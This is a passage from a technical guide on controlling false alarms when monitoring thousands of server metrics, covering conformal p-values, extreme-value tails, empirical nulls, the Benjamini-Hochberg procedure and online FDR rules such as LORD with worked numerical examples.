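Daily rhythms and slow drifts can make any of these p-values wrong. A normal morning peak looks extreme beside readings from the night, and a fault at night can be missed because it stays below the morning peak. *Structure-Adaptive Sequential Testing for Online False Discovery Rate Control* (Gang, Sun and Wang, 2020) therefore removed the trend and the seasonal pattern from counts of New York taxi passengers before testing for anomalies. The company could also keep a separate calibration set for each hour of the day, but a week then supplies only 420 readings per set, and the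 smallest possible p-value rises to 0.24%. Neighbouring readings also resemble each other, which breaks exchangeability and leaves less information in the calibration set. If the correlation between successive readings is 0.9 and fades steadily as readings get further apart, 10,000 readings estimate the average about as precisely as 500 independent ones. The company can remove much of this dependence by forecasting each reading from recent ones and ranking the forecast errors instead of the readings.

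A larger calibration set doesn't help if normal behaviour has changed since the company collected it. Araz and Spannowsky demonstrated this on simulated particle collisions in *Conformal calibration and look-elsewhere effect in anomaly detection for new-physics searches* (2026). They calibrated an anomaly score on collisions from neighbouring mass ranges, where the average score was 0.283, and applied it in a range where ordinary collisions averaged 0.292. At most 5% of the ordinary collisions should have had p-values of 0.05 or less, but 8.7% did. That figure stayed the same as they increased the calibration set from 100 to 380,000 collisions.

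They repaired the error by giving more weight to calibration scores that were more common in the new range, which brought the rate back to 5.0%. The repair also roughly doubled the typical p-value of a real signal, so the detector became less sensitive. Hennhöfer and colleagues add that weighting works only where the old and new conditions overlap. If the company's traffic reaches a level that never occurred during calibration, there are no readings to reweight.

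### The smallest p-value a calibration set can give

With *n* calibration readings, a conformal p-value can't be smaller than 1/(*n* + 1), however extreme the new reading. With 10,000 calibration readings, about a week of data from one metric, the smallest possible p-value is about 10⁻⁴. If the company paged someone at every p-value that small, it would expect up to 1,440 false pages a day. A p-value of 10⁻⁸ requires about 100 million calibration readings. Araz and Spannowsky advise choosing the size of the calibration set from the smallest p-value needed. For five standard deviations, the usual standard of discovery in particle physics, they put that size at about three million.

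The same limit affects the Benjamini-Hochberg rule, which controls the expected share of alarms that are false. The rule flags the *k* metrics with the smallest p-values, where *k* is the largest number such that the *k*-th smallest of *m* p-values is at most *k*α/*m*. With α = 10% and 10,000 metrics, flagging one metric requires a p-value of at most 10⁻⁵, flagging nine requires p-values of at most 9 × 10⁻⁵, and flagging ten requires p-values of at most 10⁻⁴. With 10,000 calibration readings, the rule therefore can't flag fewer than ten metrics. A fault that affects only one metric goes unnoticed, even if that metric is a response time that rises to an hour.

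Mary and Roquain (2021) showed in *Semi-supervised multiple testing* that the rule needs about *m*/(α*k*) calibration readings, provided the faults are large enough that it would find at least *k* of them if it knew the true distribution. With α = 0.1, detecting one faulty metric out of 10,000 takes 100,000 readings, or ten weeks of data at one reading a minute. For a fault that affects 100 metrics, 1,000 readings are enough. They also proved that unless the calibration set grows roughly in proportion to the number of tests, no method that uses only the same data can both limit the share of false alarms and match, in every situation, the detection power of a method that knows the true distribution.

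Near these limits, a small change in the size of the calibration set can determine whether the rule is able to flag a single metric. With 99,999 calibration readings, the smallest p-value is exactly 10⁻⁵ and the rule can do so, but with one fewer reading it can't. *Breakpoint based online anomaly detection* (2024) reports the same sensitivity to calibration set size for a modified version of the rule on time series, affecting both false alarms and missed anomalies.

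The software package that Hennhöfer and colleagues describe can remove the lower limit on p-values by fitting a smooth curve to the calibration scores. They warn that this version has no guarantee for a finite sample. Beyond the highest calibration reading, the p-value depends on the shape of the curve, and there are no readings to check that shape against.

### Extending the tail with extreme-value theory

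Extreme-value theory gives a better reason for choosing a particular curve. For many common distributions, the readings above a high enough level *u* approximately follow a generalized Pareto distribution. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) gives the formula for the chance that a reading *R* exceeds a threshold τ, given that it is already above *u*:

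P(*R* > τ | *R* > *u*) ≈ (1 + ξ(τ − *u*)/σ)^(−1/ξ)

The scale σ measures how far readings typically go beyond *u*, and the shape ξ measures how heavy the tail is. For a normal distribution, ξ is zero, and the formula becomes an exponential decay, exp(−(τ − *u*)/σ). For the Student t distribution in the table, ξ is 0.2.

Suppose the company has 10,000 readings of one metric and fits the curve to the highest 1%, or 100 readings. To reach a false-alarm probability of 10⁻⁸, it has to extend the curve from a chance of one in a hundred to one in a hundred million. The threshold is 13.8σ above *u* if the shape is zero, 29.8σ above if it is 0.1, and 74σ above if it is 0.2.

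With only 100 readings, the standard error of the estimated shape is about 0.1, so the company can hardly tell the first two cases apart. If it assumes a shape of zero for every metric and the true value is 0.1, the fleet raises about 170 false alarms a week instead of one.

*Extreme Conformal Prediction* (2025) warns that the fitted threshold can be too low, because the sample is finite and the formula is approximate. It proposes using a confidence interval for the threshold instead of a single estimate, which restores the guarantee if the interval is reliable. However, the chance that the interval misses the true threshold counts toward the false-alarm probability. To promise 10⁻⁸ in total, the company would need an interval that is right more than 99.999999% of the time, which has the same problem of rare events as the original threshold.

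*Certifiable State Integrity* calls a threshold from such a fit "a fitted operating point, not a certified false-alarm guarantee". Anyone who uses one should check how much it changes with the choice of *u*, how well the curve fits, and how many false alarms it raises on data not used in the fit. The method is still useful when the alternative is a normal curve, because it estimates from the readings how heavy the tail is.

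### Using the whole fleet as the reference

A week of readings from one metric is a small sample, but the fleet produces 100.8 million readings in the same week. The company can express each reading as a number of standard deviations from its own metric's average and pool them. Even if the tails differ between metrics, the share of pooled readings above a threshold predicts the total number of false crossings in a similar week. A few metrics with heavy tails may cause most of the false crossings, and the company can give those metrics higher thresholds.

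In 2004 the statistician Bradley Efron proposed using the many tests in a study to estimate what healthy results look like, an estimate called the empirical null. Mary and Roquain describe the method as adjusting a theoretical distribution that doesn't fit the data, typically by fitting a normal curve whose mean and spread are estimated from the data. The company could use the 10,000 standardised readings from one minute. If nearly all the metrics are healthy, the middle of the histogram shows how healthy readings are distributed, so the company can fit a curve to the middle and judge the extreme readings against it.

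Suppose the fitted standard deviation is 1.3 instead of 1, perhaps because the company estimated the usual fluctuations during a calm month. The old threshold of 5.73 is then only 4.4 real standard deviations, and the fleet raises about 150 false alarms a day. Multiplying the threshold by 1.3 gives 7.45 and brings false alarms back to the budgeted rate, provided the tails are normal.

An empirical null can also be narrower than the standard normal curve. Gang and colleagues used one for the taxi counts, although they estimated it over time in one series, not across many metrics. After they removed the trend and seasons and standardised what remained, the fitted normal curve had a mean of 0.028 and a spread parameter of 0.618, compared with the standard 0 and 1. Because standardising makes the overall spread equal to one, such a narrow middle means that some readings lie unusually far out.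 Those readings may be anomalies or part of a heavy tail of ordinary readings, and the fit to the middle can't distinguish between them.

The empirical null fails when many metrics change at once. If a network fault raises every metric by three standard deviations, the fitted average rises by the same amount, and no metric looks unusual. If the fault raises only half the metrics, a normal curve fitted to all the readings has an average of 1.5 and a standard deviation of 1.8. A typical affected metric is only 0.8 fitted standard deviations above that average.

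*False discovery rate control with unknown null distribution* (2019) shows how many changed metrics the method can tolerate when healthy readings follow a normal distribution with unknown mean and spread. For a large number of tests *N*, a procedure can match one that is given the true distribution only if the number of real changes grows more slowly than *N*/log *N*. For 10,000 metrics, *N*/log *N* is about 1,100. This is a rough guide and not a safe maximum, because the theorem only describes how the limit grows with *N*.

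The company can guard against this failure by monitoring the fitted average and spread as two additional metrics, with limits based on past weeks. If the metrics are independent, the average of 10,000 standardised readings has a standard error of 0.01, so even a small shift of the whole fleet is easy to detect. A correlation of 0.01 between every pair raises the standard error to 0.1, but a shift of three standard deviations would still be obvious.

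### Replay quiet periods and count the alarms

Whichever method the company chooses, it can test the thresholds by counting the alarms they raise on stored readings from weeks without faults. These weeks must be separate from the ones used to set the thresholds. If the thresholds meet the budget and the alarms are independent, the weekly count follows a Poisson distribution with an average of one. The probability of five or more alarms in a week is then 0.4%, so that many would be strong evidence that the thresholds are too low. If the metrics are correlated, however, all five alarms may come from one shared database, so the engineers should count separate episodes as well as alarms.

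One week is too short to reveal a moderate error. If the true rate is two false alarms a week, the replay produces five or more only about 5% of the time. Over ten weeks, the budget allows ten alarms, and a doubled rate produces 20 on average. If the thresholds are right, the chance of 20 or more is only 0.3%.

The company can learn more from the same data by also counting less extreme readings. On normal data, p-values of 10⁻⁶ or less should occur about 14 times a day across the fleet. If the company had calculated them from a normal distribution but the readings followed the Student t distribution in the table, it would find about 21,000 a day. Araz and Spannowsky did a similar check by comparing p-values on ordinary collisions with the uniform distribution. The check should go as far into the tail as the data allow, because agreement at 5% is weak evidence that p-values near 10⁻⁸ are accurate,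 as the first row of the table shows.

If the company picks quiet weeks by looking for weeks without alarms, the replay will confirm almost any threshold. It should use incident records and users' complaints instead. Some unnoticed faults will remain, and in a replay they look like false alarms. In a calibration set, according to *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data* (2025), their high readings usually make the p-values too large, so the system raises fewer false alarms but misses more real faults. Five such readings among 10,000 can raise the p-value of a reading just above the normal range from 1/10,001 to 6/10,001. Deleting every strange reading would be worse for the false-alarm budget, because it removes part of the normal tail and makes the thresholds too low.

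If a replay of *n* independent checks on clean data raises no alarms, it shows with 95% confidence only that the false-positive rate is below about 3/*n*. This is because the chance of no alarms at a false-positive rate of *p* is about *e*^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is about three.

After a day without a page, the company's false-page rate could still be 21 a week, and after a week without one, it could still be three a week. The company needs three weeks without a page to show that the rate is at most one a week, and longer if the metrics move together. Evidence about an individual metric builds up far more slowly. A year without an alarm covers 525,600 checks, but the metric's false-positive rate could still be 5.7 × 10⁻⁶. If all 10,000 metrics had that rate, they would raise about 575 false alarms a week.

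## Control the share of false alarms at a single check

The company's paging threshold of 10⁻⁸ stays the same however many metrics look strange. If a network fault disturbs hundreds of metrics at once, the engineers already know something is wrong and need a list of what the fault has affected. A few healthy metrics on a list of a hundred would do little harm. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure suits this kind of list. It uses all the p-values from one round, in which the company checks every metric once, and loosens the threshold when many of them are small. It limits the false discovery rate (FDR), the expected share of alarms that are false, provided the p-values are accurate.

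### The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure

The company first chooses the FDR it will accept, *q*. In each round of *m* metrics, the system then takes four steps:

1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Give the *k*-th smallest p-value, *p*₍ₖ₎, a limit of *kq*/*m*.
3. Find the largest *k* for which *p*₍ₖ₎ ≤ *kq*/*m*.
4. Flag the *k* metrics with the smallest p-values, or none if no p-value is within its limit.

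With 10,000 metrics and *q* = 0.1, the limit starts at 10⁻⁵ and rises by 10⁻⁵ with each place on the list. Suppose metrics A to F have the six smallest p-values in one round and all later p-values exceed their limits.

| Metric | p-value | Limit | Within its limit? | Estimated false share if the list ends here |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | 0.02% |
| B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | 2% |
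| C | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | No | 11% |
| D | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes | 9.5% |
| E | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | No | 14% |
| F | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | No | 18% |

The largest *k* that meets the condition is four, so the system flags A, B, C and D, even though C exceeds its own limit. Code that starts from the smallest p-value and stops at the first one over its limit would wrongly flag only A and B. It is safer to start from the largest p-value and stop at the first one within its limit.

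The last column shows why C belongs on the list. If the company used the same p-value threshold *t* for every metric, it would expect at most *mt* false alarms. Dividing *mt* by the number of alarms raised gives an estimate of the false share. Benjamini and Hochberg showed that their procedure chooses the threshold that raises the most alarms while keeping this estimate at or below *q*. A threshold at C's p-value gives 0.34 expected false alarms among three, or 11%. Raising the threshold to D's p-value adds one alarm but only 0.04 expected false alarms, so the estimate falls to 9.5%.

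The 10% limit applies to the whole list, and metrics near the bottom are more likely to be false alarms than those at the top. C and D together add 0.34 expected false alarms, an average of 17% each, compared with 2% for A and B. An engineer should investigate the list from the top down.

A Bonferroni correction at the same 10% level compares every p-value with 10⁻⁵ and flags only A and B. In return, it limits the probability of one or more false alarms to 10%. The company's paging threshold of 10⁻⁸ would flag none of the six.

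### More real faults allow a looser threshold

The advantage of Benjamini-Hochberg over Bonferroni grows with the number of faulty metrics. Suppose the metrics are independent and each fault shifts a metric by four standard deviations. The Bonferroni threshold at 10% is 4.4 standard deviations and catches 34% of the faults in a single round, regardless of how many metrics are faulty. The Benjamini-Hochberg threshold depends on how many small p-values the round contains.

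| Faulty metrics out of 10,000 | Share caught by Benjamini-Hochberg, *q* = 0.1 | Expected false alarms in the round |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 0.2 |
| 10 | 49% | 0.7 |
| 100 | 74% | 8 |
| 1,000 | 92% | 91 |

The two methods give almost the same results when there is a single fault, but with 100 faults, Benjamini-Hochberg finds 40 more of them while raising about eight false alarms.

Benjamini and Hochberg found a similar pattern in their own simulations. When all 32 tests were on real effects of various sizes, Bonferroni detected 42% of the effects and their procedure detected 65%. With only four tests, two of them on real effects, the figures were 62% and 70%. They also applied the procedure to a trial that compared two heart attack treatments on 15 outcomes. The difference in hospital death rates had a p-value of 0.0095, which was above the Bonferroni limit of 0.0033 at the 5% level, so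 it did not count as significant. The new procedure included it because 0.0095 was the fourth smallest p-value, and the Benjamini-Hochberg limit for that rank was 4 × 0.05/15, or 0.013.

When real changes are rare, it is hard to meet an FDR limit without missing most of them. Rebjock and colleagues simulated streams in which an anomaly shifted the reading by three standard deviations. The FDR rules they tested were all designed for data that arrive one reading at a time. With every rule, the share of anomalies detected fell towards zero as anomalies became rarer.

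### Why the procedure limits the false discovery rate

Wang (2022), in *Elementary proofs of several results on false discovery rate*, gives a short argument for independent metrics. If one healthy metric's p-value were replaced with zero, the procedure would flag some number of metrics, *r*. With the true p-value, the procedure flags this metric only if the p-value is at most *rq*/*m*, and in that case it still flags *r* metrics in total.

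Because *r* depends only on the other metrics, a healthy metric with an exact p-value has a probability of *rq*/*m* of causing a false alarm. When it does, it makes up 1/*r* of the alarms. Its average contribution to the false share is therefore

(*rq*/*m*) × (1/*r*) = *q*/*m*

The number *r* cancels out. A longer list gives each healthy metric a better chance of getting onto it, but each false alarm is then a smaller part of the list. If *m*₀ of the *m* metrics are healthy, adding up their contributions gives

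FDR = *q* × *m*₀/*m*

This formula does not include the size of the faults. The FDR is lower if the p-values of healthy metrics tend to be larger than they should be, which often happens when the company estimates them cautiously.

The FDR is an average over many rounds, so the share of false alarms in a single list can be much higher than 10%. An exercise in *Multiple Testing* (Hemerik, 2026) states that the probability of this share reaching a level γ is at most *q*/γ. With *q* = 0.1, no more than 20% of rounds produce a list in which at least half the alarms are false.

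### Metrics that depend on one another

The argument above no longer works if *r* is related to the healthy metric's own p-value. Benjamini and Yekutieli (2001) proved in *The Control of the False Discovery Rate in Multiple Testing under Dependency* that the FDR still stays at or below *q* × *m*₀/*m* under a form of positive dependence called *positive regression dependency on a subset*. Roughly, this means that a small p-value on any healthy metric must not make small p-values on the other metrics less likely (*False Discovery Rate and Localizing Power*, 2024).

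If the readings follow a normal distribution and only high values cause alarms, the condition holds when no healthy metric is negatively correlated with any other metric. Faulty metrics may be related to each other in any way. Many metrics that share a database or a network meet this condition. For alarms on both high and low readings, Benjamini and Yekutieli could prove the result only under stronger assumptions and left the general case open. Hemerik thinks the procedure often controls the FDR in practice, especially with p-values that count both high and low readings.

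Some groups of metrics clearly break the condition. If a load balancer divides a fixed number of requests among several servers, more requests to one server mean fewer for the others. *Conditional calibration for false discovery rate control under dependence* (2020) calls the condition "quite restrictive". *Multiple testing under negative dependence* (2022) proves a weaker limit on the FDR for negatively dependent p-values, but it avoids the large correction needed for arbitrary dependence.

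That correction also comes from Benjamini and Yekutieli. Whatever the dependence between the metrics, the FDR of the ordinary procedure is at most *q* × *m*₀/*m* multiplied by

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*m*

For 10,000 metrics, the sum is about 9.8. With *q* = 0.1, the limit on the FDR is 98%, which is hardly a guarantee. Dividing *q* by 9.8 before starting brings the limit back to 10%. Wang notes that the bound cannot be improved in general, but very few systems are likely to come near it. Benjamini and Yekutieli describe the pattern of dependence that reaches it when all metrics are healthy as "quite bizarre, and rarely encountered in practice".

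On the list of six metrics, the correction lowers the first limit to 1.02 × 10⁻⁶ and the second to 2.04 × 10⁻⁶. The company would flag only A, the one metric within its limit. Bonferroni flags two and is also valid under any dependence. The corrected limit exceeds Bonferroni's 10⁻⁵ only from the tenth place onwards. Bonferroni, which also offers a stronger guarantee, is therefore the better choice for a company that expects fewer than ten alarms per round.

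The correction can be worthwhile for longer lists. With 100 independent faults of four standard deviations, it finds about 48, compared with 34 for Bonferroni and 74 for the ordinary procedure. *False discovery rate control with e-values* (2020) studies a variant that needs no correction for dependence because it replaces p-values with e-values, which are measures of evidence that average at most one on a healthy metric.

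### Storey's adaptive version

The ordinary procedure is stricter than necessary when many metrics are faulty. If half the metrics are faulty, *m*₀/*m* is 0.5 and a target of 10% gives an actual FDR of 5%. The company could double *q* and still meet its target, but it does not know how many metrics are healthy.

The statistician John Storey and colleagues proposed a modified procedure, which *False discovery rate control with compound p-values* (2025) includes in its review of the field. The modification estimates the healthy share from the large p-values. Healthy metrics produce p-values spread evenly between 0 and 1, while faulty metrics mostly produce small ones. About half the healthy metrics, and few of the faulty ones, should therefore have p-values above 0.5. More generally, for a cut-off λ, the estimate is

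healthy share ≈ (1 + number of p-values above λ) / (*m*(1 − λ))

The system then runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with *q* divided by this estimate. Suppose 2,000 of the company's 10,000 metrics have large faults. About 4,000 of the other 8,000 have p-values above 0.5, so the estimate is 4,001/5,000, or about 80%. Dividing by it raises *q* from 0.1 to 0.125, which raises every limit by a quarter.

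The gain is almost zero in ordinary operation. If 1% of metrics are faulty, the correct adjustment raises the limits by only 1%. The estimate of the healthy share has a standard error of about 1% even with independent metrics, so chance affects the limits as much as the real faults do. On the list of six metrics, E would qualify only if the estimated healthy share were 71% or less, which would mean that nearly 3,000 metrics had failed. Rebjock and colleagues similarly found that adaptive rules for streams detected slightly more than simpler ones mainly when over half the tests involved a real change.

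The adaptive version can also be risky when metrics move together. Suppose the events "p-value above 0.5" have a correlation of 0.01 between every pair of metrics. The standard error of the estimate then rises from 1% to 10%. If many healthy metrics happen to have small p-values in the same minute, the system may estimate that only 80% of the fleet is healthy and loosen its limits, even though nothing is wrong. For a fleet with few faults, setting the healthy share to 100% is simpler and loses almost nothing.

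### Weighted p-values

The company can use what it knew about individual metrics before the round began to give each one a weight, with the weights averaging one across the fleet. It then divides each p-value by its metric's weight and runs the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure on the results. A weight above one makes an alarm easier to raise, and a weight below one makes it harder.

The proof for independent metrics needs only a small change. A healthy metric with weight *w* contributes *wq*/*m* to the FDR instead of *q*/*m*. The weights of all *m* metrics add up to *m*, so the healthy metrics can't contribute more than *q* in total. As with a divided false-alarm budget, the company must choose the weights before it sees the readings.

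Suppose the company gives half the total weight to the 100 metrics that measure whether customers can log in and pay. Each of them gets a weight of 50, and each of the other 9,900 gets about 0.505. If E is one of the 100, its weighted p-value falls from 7 × 10⁻⁵ to 1.4 × 10⁻⁶. If A, B, C, D and F are among the other 9,900, their weighted p-values are almost double the originals.

| Metric | p-value | Weight | Weighted p-value | Limit after sorting | Flagged? |
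|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.505 | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| E | 7 × 10⁻⁵ | 50 | 1.4 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| B | 4 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.505 | 7.9 × 10⁻⁶ | 3 × 10⁻⁵ | Yes |
| C | 3.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.505 | 6.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 4 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| D | 3.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 0.505 | 7.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | No |
| F | 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.505 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴ | 6 × 10⁻⁵ | No |

If the other critical metrics have ordinary readings, the system flags A, B and E. The company gains an alarm about payments and loses two about minor metrics. Unlike Storey's adjustment, weighting can help when almost every metric is healthy, because it depends on which metrics matter or tend to fail rather than how many have failed. Poorly chosen weights still keep the FDR within its limit, but they make the system miss more faults.

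### When nothing is wrong

When the fleet is healthy, every alarm is false, so the FDR is the probability of raising any alarm. With independent metrics and exact p-values, the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure at level *q* raises at least one false alarm in exactly a fraction *q* of rounds when the fleet is healthy. An FDR of 10% therefore doesn't guarantee that nine in ten alarms will be real.

The company runs 1,440 rounds a day. At *q* = 0.1, about 144 of them, or one every ten minutes, contain at least one false alarm. Some contain several. A large fleet averages *q*/(1 − *q*)² false alarms per round, or about 178 a day.

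If the fleet also has ten real alarms on an ordinary day, each in a different minute, about 95% of the day's alarms are false, even though the FDR is at most 10% in every round. The two figures differ because nine out of ten quiet rounds have no alarms and count as zero in the average.

Benjamini and Yekutieli note that limiting the FDR separately in several sets of tests also limits it for all the sets together, provided each set is large and does not consist only of healthy cases. In most minutes, all of the company's metrics are healthy, so limiting the FDR in each minute does not limit it for the whole day.

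Correlation between metrics can multiply the average number of false alarms. If the fleet has 100 groups of 100 perfectly correlated metrics, all the metrics in a group have the same p-value. The whole group qualifies if that p-value is 10⁻³ or less, because the limit for the hundredth place is 100 × 10⁻⁵. The chance of any false alarm in a quiet round is still 10%, but a round that has any now has at least 100. The average rises from 178 to about 17,700 false alarms a day. With a fixed threshold, the same correlation would not change the average.

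The company can reduce false alarms by choosing a smaller *q*. The table also gives the share of faults the company would catch in one round if 100 metrics shifted by four standard deviations.

| *q* | Rounds with a false alarm in a healthy fleet | Limit for the smallest p-value | Share of the 100 faults caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 144 a day | 10⁻⁵ | 74% |
| 0.01 | 14 a day | 10⁻⁶ | 47% |
| 0.001 | 10 a week | 10⁻⁷ | 24% |
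| 0.0001 | 1 a week | 10⁻⁸ | 9% |

To have only one round a week with a false alarm, the company needs *q* to be 1/10,080, or about 10⁻⁴. The limit for the smallest p-value is then 10⁻⁸, the same as the Bonferroni threshold the company already uses for pages, so a fault in a single metric is no easier to detect. When 100 metrics fail together, the procedure catches about nine of them instead of four, but one alarm is enough to page the engineer.

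### When to limit the share and when to limit the count

The FDR is the right target when someone will work through a list and most lists contain real changes. After a faulty software release, the company may want to know which of its 10,000 metrics have changed. If about 500 have changed, a list with 50 false entries is still useful, and the engineers can check the strongest cases first. Benjamini and Yekutieli suggest that *q* can be higher than the usual significance levels when the purpose is to select candidates for further research. A company that can check doubtful metrics quickly might accept a *q* of 20%.

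Testing less often also reduces false alarms. If the company tests each metric's daily average once a day with *q* = 0.1, a healthy fleet produces a false list about once every ten days, which may be acceptable for a ticket that an engineer reads in the morning. Running the same procedure every minute would produce about 144 false lists a day.

When an investigation continues over several rounds, the engineers may prefer to wait for more readings on metrics such as E and F. Bartroff and Song (2013), in *Sequential Tests of Multiple Hypotheses Controlling False Discovery and Nondiscovery Rates*, extended the procedure to this situation. The system flags a stream when its accumulated evidence crosses an upper threshold, clears it when the evidence crosses a lower threshold, and keeps sampling the rest. The method limits both the expected share of flagged streams that are false alarms and the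 expected share of cleared streams that are faulty. If the streams can depend on each other in any way, both limits become looser by a factor that grows with the logarithm of the number of streams.

For pages, the company should limit the number of false alarms per week, because each one can wake an engineer and most minutes contain no real fault. To do this, it should keep its fixed threshold of 10⁻⁸ or use a CUSUM chart with the same false-alarm budget.

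When a metric crosses the paging threshold, the system can still run the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure with *q* = 0.1 on all the metrics from that minute and attach the resulting list to the page. Benjamini and Hochberg's proof holds whatever p-values the faulty metrics have, so the expected false share of the list is still at most 10% if the page comes from a faulty metric and the healthy metrics are independent of it and of one another. If the page itself is false, the rest of the list may be false too, but with accurate p-values a false page occurs only about once a week.

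## Control false alarms when monitoring never stops

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure ranks all the p-values in a round before it flags any metric. A company that wants to limit the share of false alarms over months can't rank all its p-values first, because it has to decide about each reading before later ones arrive. Other rules set each threshold from past results alone and still limit the false discovery rate (FDR) of all the alarms so far. These rules suit faults that appear in a single reading, such as a spike. For faults that persist, other methods accumulate evidence on each metric and keep a current list of those that seem to have changed.

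### Alpha-investing and LORD

Dean Foster and Robert Stine introduced the first rule of this kind, alpha-investing, in 2008. It works like a bank account. The company starts with a balance of permitted error, the alpha-wealth, which is smaller than its FDR target α. Each check costs part of the balance, and each alarm pays a reward into it:

new balance = old balance − cost of the check + reward if the check raises an alarm

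The balance may never fall below zero. Each alarm adds a reward to the balance because the FDR is the share of alarms that are false. If the target is 10%, ten alarms leave room for one false alarm, and twenty leave room for two.

Alpha-investing limits a modified form of the FDR. A later rule, LORD, limits the FDR itself. Let αₙ be the largest p-value that raises an alarm at check *n*, and let *R*ₙ be the number of alarms up to that check. As Rebjock and colleagues describe it, LORD chooses its thresholds so that at every check

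(α₁ + α₂ + … + αₙ) / max(*R*ₙ, 1) ≤ α

The sum is the largest number of false alarms to expect so far, so the fraction estimates the share of alarms that are false, much as Benjamini-Hochberg does within one round. The FDR stays at or below α at every check if each healthy metric's p-value is independent of all the other p-values and an extra alarm never makes a later threshold stricter.

A common version of LORD uses a decreasing sequence γ₁, γ₂, … that adds up to one. Until the first alarm, the threshold at check *n* is *w*₀γₙ, where *w*₀ is the starting balance. Each alarm then starts another copy of the sequence, which raises the threshold at later checks. The first alarm adds (α − *w*₀)γⱼ to the threshold *j* checks later, and each subsequent alarm adds αγⱼ. The first adds less because the starting balance has already used part of α. The threshold therefore jumps after an alarm and then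 shrinks.

Two further rules, SAFFRON and ADDIS, are designed to save some of the balance. SAFFRON is the counterpart of Storey's adaptive procedure. It omits from the sum every check whose p-value is below a cut-off, usually 0.5, and doubles the contribution of the rest. ADDIS also omits checks with very large p-values, which helps when healthy metrics produce more of them than expected. Neither rule saves much in a fleet where nearly every metric is healthy.

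### Alpha-death in quiet periods

Suppose the company treats all the checks on its 10,000 metrics as one long series, with a target of 10% and a starting balance of 0.05. With the sequence that Rebjock and colleagues use for LORD, the threshold falls as follows until an alarm occurs.

| Time without an alarm | Threshold on the p-value | Chance of catching a four-deviation fault at one check |
|---|---|---|
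| First check | 3 × 10⁻³ | 84% |
| 1 minute | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 11% |
| 1 hour | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | 2% |
| 1 day | 8 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.6% |
| 1 week | 1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.2% |

After about 15 minutes, the threshold is already stricter than the company's paging threshold of 10⁻⁸. Statisticians call this alpha-death. Once the threshold is close to zero, the system misses the next fault, so it gets no reward and the threshold drops further.

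Choosing a better sequence of thresholds can't remove the problem. In a healthy fleet, the FDR at any moment is the probability that an alarm has occurred by then. To keep it below 10% forever, the chance of ever raising an alarm must stay below 10%. If the checks are independent and the p-values are exact, the thresholds before the first alarm can add up to at most about 0.105, however long monitoring continues. A constant threshold, however small, eventually adds up to more than this. If the company shrinks the thresholds more slowly, it has to make the early ones stricter.

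A busy period can cause the opposite problem, known as piggybacking. A run of real alarms builds up a large balance, which loosens the thresholds that follow and lets through a series of false alarms. Gang and colleagues address both problems with a rule that distinguishes strong alarms from weak ones. It estimates the probability that a metric is normal given its reading, and keeps the average of these probabilities over all alarms at or below α. With α at 10%, an alarm that has a 2% chance of being false leaves eight percentage points unused, and a later alarm with a 15% chance can use five of them. A reading with less than a 10% chance of being normal can always raise an alarm, so the threshold never shrinks to zero.

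To use this rule, the company has to estimate how common and how large faults are. If 1 check in 10,000 is on a metric with a fault of four standard deviations, a reading of about 4.85 standard deviations has a 10% chance of coming from a metric without a fault. A threshold there would produce about nine false crossings a day and 285 real ones, a false share of 3%. In a month without faults, it would still produce about nine false crossings a day, but no real ones. The rule limits the FDR on average over fleets in which faults occur as often as the company assumed, so it can permit false alarms that LORD would not.

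### Letting old alarms fade

In 2017 Aaditya Ramdas and colleagues suggested measuring the FDR with a decaying memory. Each new check multiplies the weight of every earlier alarm by a factor δ slightly below one. With δ = 0.99, an alarm from 100 checks ago counts for 37% of a new one. Their thresholds still fell quickly to zero after an alarm, so they proposed pausing testing until the estimated FDR had recovered. Rebjock and colleagues objected that the system would miss even the most extreme anomalies during a pause, and that it had no guarantee of controlling the FDR after testing resumed.

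They proposed a version of LORD whose thresholds can't fall below a fixed minimum. It limits

E(*V* / (*R* + η)) ≤ α

where *V* and *R* are the numbers of false alarms and of all alarms, with old alarms counting for less, and η is a small positive number that the user chooses. However long the quiet period, the threshold never falls below αη(1 − δ).

With α = 0.1, η = 1 and δ = 0.99, the minimum is 0.1 × 1 × 0.01 = 0.001. This is far too loose for 14.4 million checks a day, because a healthy fleet would raise 14,400 false alarms. The guarantee still holds because a memory of about 100 checks contains 0.1 false alarms on average, so it usually contains almost none and the ratio is close to zero. During a quiet period, the rule is a fixed threshold with a budget of αη false alarms per memory length. To bring the minimum down to 10⁻⁸ with the same α and η, the company would need a memory of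 10 million checks. That is about 17 hours if all the metrics share one sequence, but 19 years if each metric has its own.

Rebjock and colleagues tested the rules on simulated data with a target of 10% and δ = 0.99. They generated 100 series of 20,000 readings for each proportion of anomalies, from 1 in 10,000 to 90%. When anomalies were rare, the precision of the ordinary rules looked high only because they hardly ever raised an alarm. The versions with decaying memory still caught a substantial fraction of the anomalies and kept the decaying FDR within its limit, but their ordinary precision fell as anomalies became rarer. This is expected, because a minimum threshold of 0.001 produces about 20 false alarms in a series of 20,000 readings, while at the lowest proportion the series contains only two anomalies.

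On the server measurements, where 4.16% of the moments were anomalous, the rules with decaying memory came much closer to their own target than any rule came to the ordinary FDR target. They also caught more anomalies than the ordinary rules at the same actual FDR. Rebjock and colleagues warn that public datasets like this one tend to contain more anomalies than is realistic, and that decaying memory isn't needed when alarms are this frequent.

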